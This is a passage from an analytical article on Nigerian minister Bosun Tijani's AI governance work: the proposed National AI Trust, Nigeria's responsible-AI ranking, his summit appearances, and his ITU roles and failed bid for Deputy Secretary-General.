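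The plan at that stage was for the Trust to include ten AI experts and two ministers, Tijani and the minister of science. *National Artificial Intelligence Trust* (2025), Nigeria's entry in the policy database of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, lists the Trust's tasks as raising resources, providing oversight and guiding AI development in Nigeria. It also mentions making sure that investment in AI is strategic. By the London meeting, the ministry was describing an independent body of trustees.

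Official descriptions of its progress are confusing, because government bodies treated the Trust as existing before anyone had settled its design.

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | The ministry announces cabinet approval | Digital Policy Alert |
| 9 July 2025 | Nigeria adds the Trust to the OECD database, where its status is "active" | *National Artificial Intelligence Trust* |
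| April 2026 | A government list of achievements includes the Trust as established | NCAIR |
| June 2026 | First design meeting, in London | Warwick Business School |
| 29 July 2026 | Second design meeting, in Lagos | CcHUB |
| 4 August 2026 | Third design meeting, in Abuja | CcHUB |

In London, Tijani said of the Trust that "this has never been done before", Warwick Business School reported, but he did not specify what was new about it. National bodies that oversee AI already exist, including one that Spain created in 2023, although it is a state agency. The AU strategy had also already recommended independent oversight institutions. The Trust may be new in having trustees outside government both oversee a country's AI and help to finance it. The organisers themselves looked for precedents, since two Warwick academics gave a talk comparing institutional designs.

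Nigeria elects a president in early 2027, and Tijani hopes the Trust will outlast the present government. He expects it to survive if it can "demonstrate impact and show its value". A useful body is harder to abolish, but a new president may see little use in one that has barely started, or may want other people to run it. An act of the legislature would protect the Trust better, because a later government would need the legislature's consent to repeal the act.

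The Trust does not yet seem to have such an act behind it. CcHUB's *Shaping the Nigeria AI Trust* describes it as a new independent body "being established under a presidential directive", which a later president can normally withdraw. The participants in Lagos and Abuja discussed how to give the Trust a lasting legal form, make it financially independent and choose its members legitimately. These sensible questions were still open 18 months after the cabinet's approval. As far as published reports show, the government has not since named any trustees, set a budget or sent a bill on the Trust to the legislature.

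Its powers are just as unclear. The OECD database lists the Trust as a non-binding initiative. TechandBiz reported that the ministry envisions it as more than a regulator, which implies some regulatory role, but no published account describes any power to inspect a company, stop a harmful system or fine anyone. It therefore falls short of the institutions the African Union recommends, which would enforce standards and hear complaints.

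Tijani also connects the Trust with Africa's place in the world. "We need participation beyond the US and the West", he said in London, arguing that the Trust could help because AI systems now reach countries with very different circumstances. A respected Nigerian institution might well give Nigerian delegates better evidence and more standing abroad. But it would represent Nigeria, and no other African country would have a say in who sits on it. Its value to the wider continent would be more as a model, which other African countries could adapt, as Angela Aneke, the business school's regional chair for Africa, said at the meeting.

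### How independent could the Trust be?

The planned membership gives the government two of twelve seats, too few to outvote the experts. But if the president or the minister appoints the other ten members and can dismiss them, the small number of government seats does little to keep the body independent. A ministry that funds the watchdog each year can also weaken it by cutting its budget.

The Trust's tasks could also conflict. It is supposed to both attract investment in AI and oversee AI, and a trustee who has just persuaded a company to build in Nigeria may hesitate to criticise its product. Separate bodies for promotion and oversight would avoid this. The proposed National AI Commission could perhaps take over the oversight, but it is unclear how it and the Trust would fit together.

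CcHUB, which Tijani led until he became minister, helped to organise the London meeting and is the "research and design lead" for the Trust, with support from the American MacArthur Foundation. Its managing director, Ojoma Ochai, presented the background briefing and introduced the working sessions in Lagos and Abuja. Tijani opened the Abuja meeting by explaining, among other things, what his ministry required from the group.

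CcHUB is a natural choice because it is one of the best-known technology organisations in Africa and has years of experience in bringing such groups together. The accounts of the meetings contain no sign of impropriety, but also no explanation of how CcHUB got the role. A minister's former organisation is designing a body that should be able to criticise his ministry. Even if the design is excellent, opponents could use that link to dismiss the Trust as his personal project, which would hurt its chances under another government. Selecting trustees openly and publishing the reasons for CcHUB's appointment would address much of this concern.

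### Paper rules and a high ranking

Critics of African AI policy complain that governments announce institutions and strategies without any means of enforcement. Whitehead (2026), in *When Governance Architecture Is Not Governance*, argues that Africa has real momentum on AI but no real governance beneath it. Ochube (2026), in *Ambition without architecture*, warns that Nigeria's lack of binding AI legislation will cause growing harm across society. The Trust, as it stands, does not resolve Ochube's concern, because it is neither a law nor a body with known powers to enforce one.

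About three weeks after Ochube's article, Nigeria ranked first in Africa and 38th in the world, up from 80th in 2024, in the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI (Odoh, 2026, *Nigeria Ranks Africa’s First On Global AI Ranking Index*). Tijani said the rise reflected "deliberate work" on inclusive and responsible AI, and he took it as support for his belief that Africa must help decide how the world governs the technology.

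The Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank in Cape Town, compiles the index. It assessed 135 countries on inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the use of AI in public services, according to Techeconomy. The index does not rank countries by their ability to build AI. The centre praised Nigeria for teaching people about AI, including through Tijani's technical training programme. It also credited the Data Protection Act and a 2025 directive that requires parental consent for the use of children's data and restricts fully automated decisions.

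Nigeria has no AI law, but it does have some binding rules that apply to AI, though the Data Protection Act is not Tijani's work. Nigeria scored only 45.93 in the ranking, apparently out of 100, so its lead over Egypt and Kenya reflects low scores elsewhere as much as its own policies. Its rise of 42 places in two years is large enough that changes in the index's method may explain part of it.

The centre's own findings support the critics on enforcement. It found evidence that 55% of countries with a framework for responsible AI were carrying it out, but only 45% of those in the Global South. Techeconomy's report does not break down Nigeria's score enough to show how well the country enforces its rules.

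## How does he want Africa to be heard in international forums?

In November 2023, less than three months after becoming minister, Tijani took his case to the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where he represented Nigeria. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration at the summit. Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda were the only African countries among them.

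### What he said at Bletchley about risk

The declaration deals mainly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models. Its signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" in these models, according to the British diplomatic statement behind Arise TV's *28 Countries Agree To Safe and Responsible Development of Frontier AI*. They feared deliberate misuse and loss of control, above all in cybersecurity, biotechnology and misinformation. They held developers particularly responsible for testing their systems and agreed to support an international network of safety research. They also noted bias and privacy risks outside frontier AI.

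In his own comment in the same statement, Tijani instead called AI an unprecedented opportunity to apply knowledge to social and economic problems, and said policymakers had a duty to ensure that Nigeria could "participate and mainstream value creation from AI". He also wanted to work with "long-standing allies" to build Nigeria's skills. He did not mention misuse, loss of control or any other harm.

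He was a little more cautious in his speech at the summit. He praised AI as a way to give everyone access to knowledge, then said it was necessary to ensure its "safe ethical and inclusive development", according to Condia. The speech does not survive in full, so he may have said more.

His emphasis on taking part is understandable. Nigeria had no company building frontier models, so the declaration's demands on developers applied to firms in other countries, over which a Nigerian minister had little influence. He had more influence over whether Nigerians learned to use and build AI. But frontier risks can harm Nigeria even if it has no AI industry of its own. If criminals used a foreign model to break into a Lagos bank, for example, Nigerians would bear the loss. That would have been a strong argument for giving African governments a say in how foreign developers test their models, but Tijani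 did not make it in his written comment.

At GITEX Nigeria in 2025, Tijani stressed the danger that AI would widen the gap between nations. In July 2026 he said AI should be "trusted, inclusive", but didn't name a particular harm. Judging by these statements, he worries at least as much about Africans missing out on AI as about AI harming them. They are a small sample, though, and he may well have discussed dangerous uses of AI elsewhere.

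### Paris, New Delhi and the UN Global Dialogue

Tijani probably attended the next large in-person summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Tech and Biz's *Minister Bosun Tijani Engages Global Leaders to Strengthen AI Development* (2025) reports that he was at an unnamed "global summit" during the week of 10–14 February, when the Paris meeting took place. He reportedly joined talks on responsible AI and governance frameworks, but the article does not quote him. Its most specific passage describes a meeting where he and President Tinubu discussed AI education, digital infrastructure and support for Nigerian start-ups with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

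Tijani may have missed the following summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, which was supposed to give the Global South more influence. In *India AI Impact Summit*, an article for the African digital policy group CIPESA, Nalwoga counted African heads of state from only Mauritius and Seychelles, and ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. Nigeria is not on her list, though she may have overlooked him.

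Nalwoga also writes that the summit largely sidelined African campaigners, academics and business leaders, while technology giants and delegations from rich countries dominated. Only eleven African countries endorsed the final declaration, which she attributes to either poor consultation or an agenda that did not match African priorities.

Another possible reason is that few senior Africans attended. Only six African countries sent a head of state or a minister, so at least five others must have endorsed the declaration without sending either. A government can therefore sign such a text without having had much part in it. Governments can probably influence a declaration more before the summit, while officials are still preparing it. Rwanda, for instance, co-chaired the working group on human capital, which may have given it more influence than a minister's speech would have.

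The United Nations has a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss how to govern AI. It met in Geneva in July 2026, according to *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (Munga, 2026). Tijani was due in Geneva that month for a separate event, the ITU's session on Nigeria's digital economy, but this does not show that he took part in the Dialogue.

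### Chairing the ITU Council

Tijani's 2026 work in standing institutions is much better documented than his work at summits. On 28 April he began chairing the ITU Council, after serving as its vice-chair in 2025. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Alexander (2026) explains that the Council's 48 member states control the agency's money and steer how it carries out its policies. Alexander is a former American official who managed the end of US government oversight of the internet's naming system.

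The Council can influence how much the ITU spends on work such as AI standards or training for officials. Its chair leads the debates and helps members reach agreement, but cannot set the budget alone. The chair also has to be fair to all members, which makes it awkward to use the post to push for Africa in particular.

During the session's second week, members made decisions in preparation for the ITU's November conference in Doha. The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy mentions no decision on AI in its review of those weeks. Its press office did describe the chairmanship as part of Nigeria's intent to "help shape the rules of the global digital order". The aims it attributed to Tijani himself were more modest, such as leading collectively and keeping the ITU relevant.

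He spent much of the rest of May preparing African governments for Doha. He met the ATU's secretary-general in Kenya and the South African communications minister in Cape Town, and then joined a preparatory meeting of African states at Victoria Falls in Zimbabwe. By then he was also a candidate for Deputy Secretary-General of the ITU, its second-highest post. The ministry's review did not mention his candidacy, but the trips probably helped his campaign as well as the common African position.

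### One voice at the ATU

At the opening of the ATU conference in Abuja on 23 July 2026, Tijani gave his clearest account of how Africa should make itself heard. "Africa must arrive prepared, united and credible", he said, as quoted in the ministry's *ATU Plenipotentiary Conference Kicks Off in Abuja with Vice President Kashim Shettima* (2026). He asked African governments to invest in technical preparation and to speak with one voice "where our interests align".

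That condition fits his earlier caution about continental approaches to AI, because a government wouldn't have to give up its own position for the sake of unity.

The same ministry release contains a blunter demand from Vice President Kashim Shettima, that "Africa must assume a more prominent role in shaping the global digital agenda". His address, which Ibrahim Hadejia, a senior aide to the president, delivered for him, also included the complaint that global technology policy had long neglected African priorities. Tijani put more of the responsibility on Africans, saying that Africa must be "ready to participate" wherever others are making digital rules.

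He can use the ATU to organise this, but it gives him no direct power over AI. At the Abuja conference he invited the other members to join Nigeria's project on language models, and each government could decide whether to join. The connectivity declaration that members adopted covers topics including spectrum, fibre, consumer protection, cybersecurity and affordability, but the ministry's summary of it does not mention AI.

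Speaking with one voice may also be difficult. ATU members needed four rounds to elect their next secretary-general, Kezias Kazuba Mwale of Zambia, who won 21 of the 34 votes in the last round. About a third of the 52 member states cast no vote in that round. Some may have been absent or ineligible, and a contested election doesn't show that members disagree about AI. Still, a common position carries less weight if many members take no part in forming it.

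Nigeria took over the chairmanship of the conference from Algeria for the next four-year cycle. Tijani accepted it on the country's behalf, so Nigeria should keep the role even if he leaves office.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

Tijani's most direct role in international AI policy is his seat on the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU launched on 2 July 2026. The Commission has about forty members from governments, companies and international organisations. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Salesforce co-founder Marc Benioff chair it, and the ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is vice-chair. It can bring people together and make recommendations to governments and companies, but it cannot require them to act.

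When Tijani joined the AI for Good Global Commission as a founding member, he said of AI that "we must ensure that its benefits are accessible to all countries and all people", as quoted in the ministry's *Honourable Minister, Dr. ‘Bosun Tijani Joins AI for Good Global Commission*. He added that Nigeria would work with partners on AI that creates opportunities for its young people. These remarks are close to what he had said at Bletchley, but with more emphasis on trust.

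Jane Munga, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment and a former adviser to Kenya's government, asks what the Commission can deliver that other bodies cannot. Its agenda overlaps with those of the UN Global Dialogue, the World Summit on the Information Society (a long-running forum on digital cooperation) and a new UN scientific panel on AI. All of them met in Geneva that July.

The Commission is modelled on the Broadband Commission, which worked on internet access for fifteen years. It issued more than seventy recommendations and helped start a project to connect schools, but it missed several targets, including getting everyone online. Munga notes that only 36% of people in Africa use the internet. The new Commission could just as easily produce many recommendations that few governments or companies follow.

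Munga still sees the Commission's membership as an unusual opportunity for Africa. Kagame sits on the Commission with an African Union commissioner and the digital ministers of Nigeria, Togo and Namibia, which makes Africans its largest group of policymakers. MTN also has a seat. Munga suggests that the African members coordinate around priorities the continent has already agreed on.

Munga's suggestions for the Commission give a fair idea of what success would look like:

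- It could use its corporate members to help finance AI in developing regions. The $60 billion fund that African governments announced in Kigali has yet to start, and Africa's infrastructure in general is short of $68 billion to $100 billion a year.
- It could promote AI standards and support practical uses of AI in farming, health, education and climate policy.
- It could turn the UN scientific panel's yearly findings on risk into steps that governments can take.

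The Commission's corporate members have the money and computing power that Africa lacks. According to Munga, only 5% of the continent's AI specialists can get the computing power they need. But she warns that spreading AI through the same few firms could reproduce the concentration of power that the Commission is meant to address. Companies on the Commission may be more willing to sell or donate access to their systems than to support African competitors.

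On balance, taking such a seat seems worthwhile. Nigeria gives up little by doing so, and Nalwoga's account of New Delhi shows how easily a summit can go ahead with few Africans in the important sessions. The seat would be more useful if the African members asked for something specific, such as a fixed amount of computing time for African researchers, because they could later check whether the companies had provided it.

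### The campaign for Deputy Secretary-General

As Deputy Secretary-General of the ITU, the post he sought, Tijani would have had more say over the agency's daily work than over AI policy. The post is one of five top positions elected by member states, whereas other UN agencies have a single elected head, according to ITU's *Election process PP22*. Tijani described the job as that of a chief operating officer. Its holder could, for instance, improve how the ITU's departments cooperate on AI standards, but would have to follow policies set by the member states.

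In his manifesto, which the Secretary-General circulated on 8 May 2026 in ITU's *Candidacy for the Post of Deputy Secretary-General*, Tijani compares the world's digital infrastructure to a railway and describes AI mainly as a source of traffic on it. He argues that the growth of AI and other data-intensive technologies makes reliable and compatible networks more important. He also praises AI translation tools for making the ITU more efficient and lists AI for running networks as a subject for joint research with universities.

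None of the manifesto's six regional programmes, including the one for Africa, mentions AI. There he promised to support affordable and reliable internet access, digital skills, cheaper devices and shared infrastructure. Nigeria's AI strategy and N-ATLAS appear only in his CV. He promised to support "governance frameworks" for digital infrastructure in general, but did not ask for an African role in writing AI rules.

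The ITU's responsibilities explain part of this, since its traditional work is telecommunications and 2.2 billion people are still offline. His need for votes from outside the ATU probably explains the rest. If all 194 ITU member states vote, a candidate needs 98 votes for a majority. The ATU has only 52 members, so even with all their votes, Tijani would have needed 46 more.

He therefore made offers to many different groups. He offered small island states a stronger ITU presence in the Pacific, Arab states help rebuilding damaged networks, and Europeans closer cooperation on standards. He promised countries and companies with satellites that he would spend a surplus of 11.44 million Swiss francs on clearing a backlog of satellite filings. He also pledged to respect the sovereign rights of member states.

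The manifesto is therefore weak evidence that he had lost interest in African AI. It fits his view that a country needs connectivity before it can benefit from AI. But it suggests a limit to what he could have achieved for Africa from inside the ITU, because a deputy head who had promised to serve every region could hardly have campaigned for one.

### The result in Doha

Tijani did not get the post. On 12 November 2026 the member states re-elected Bogdan-Martin, who was unopposed, and the contest for deputy went to a third round, according to The Peninsula's *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy’s election heads to third round* (2026). Alexander reports that Adel Darwish of Bahrain won the contest for deputy.

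Africa also lost its only top post when Nele Leosk of Estonia unseated Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe as director of the Development Bureau, the part of the ITU that helps poorer countries get online. The ITU's leaders now come from the United States, Bahrain, Japan, France and Estonia. Alexander welcomes the outcome as good for an open internet, but it was a clear setback for Tijani, who had spent months asking Africa to arrive united.

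His defeat is weak evidence of how other countries see his ideas on AI, because he had hardly campaigned on them. ITU elections use secret ballots, so outsiders can't tell whether African states voted together. Even if they did, they could not have elected him without support from other regions, so his defeat doesn't prove that African unity failed.

Nigeria kept its seat on the ITU Council for 2027–2030, as Ajayi reported, so it will still have a vote on the agency's budget, including any money for AI. But the seat belongs to the country, and Tijani's chairmanship covers only 2026.
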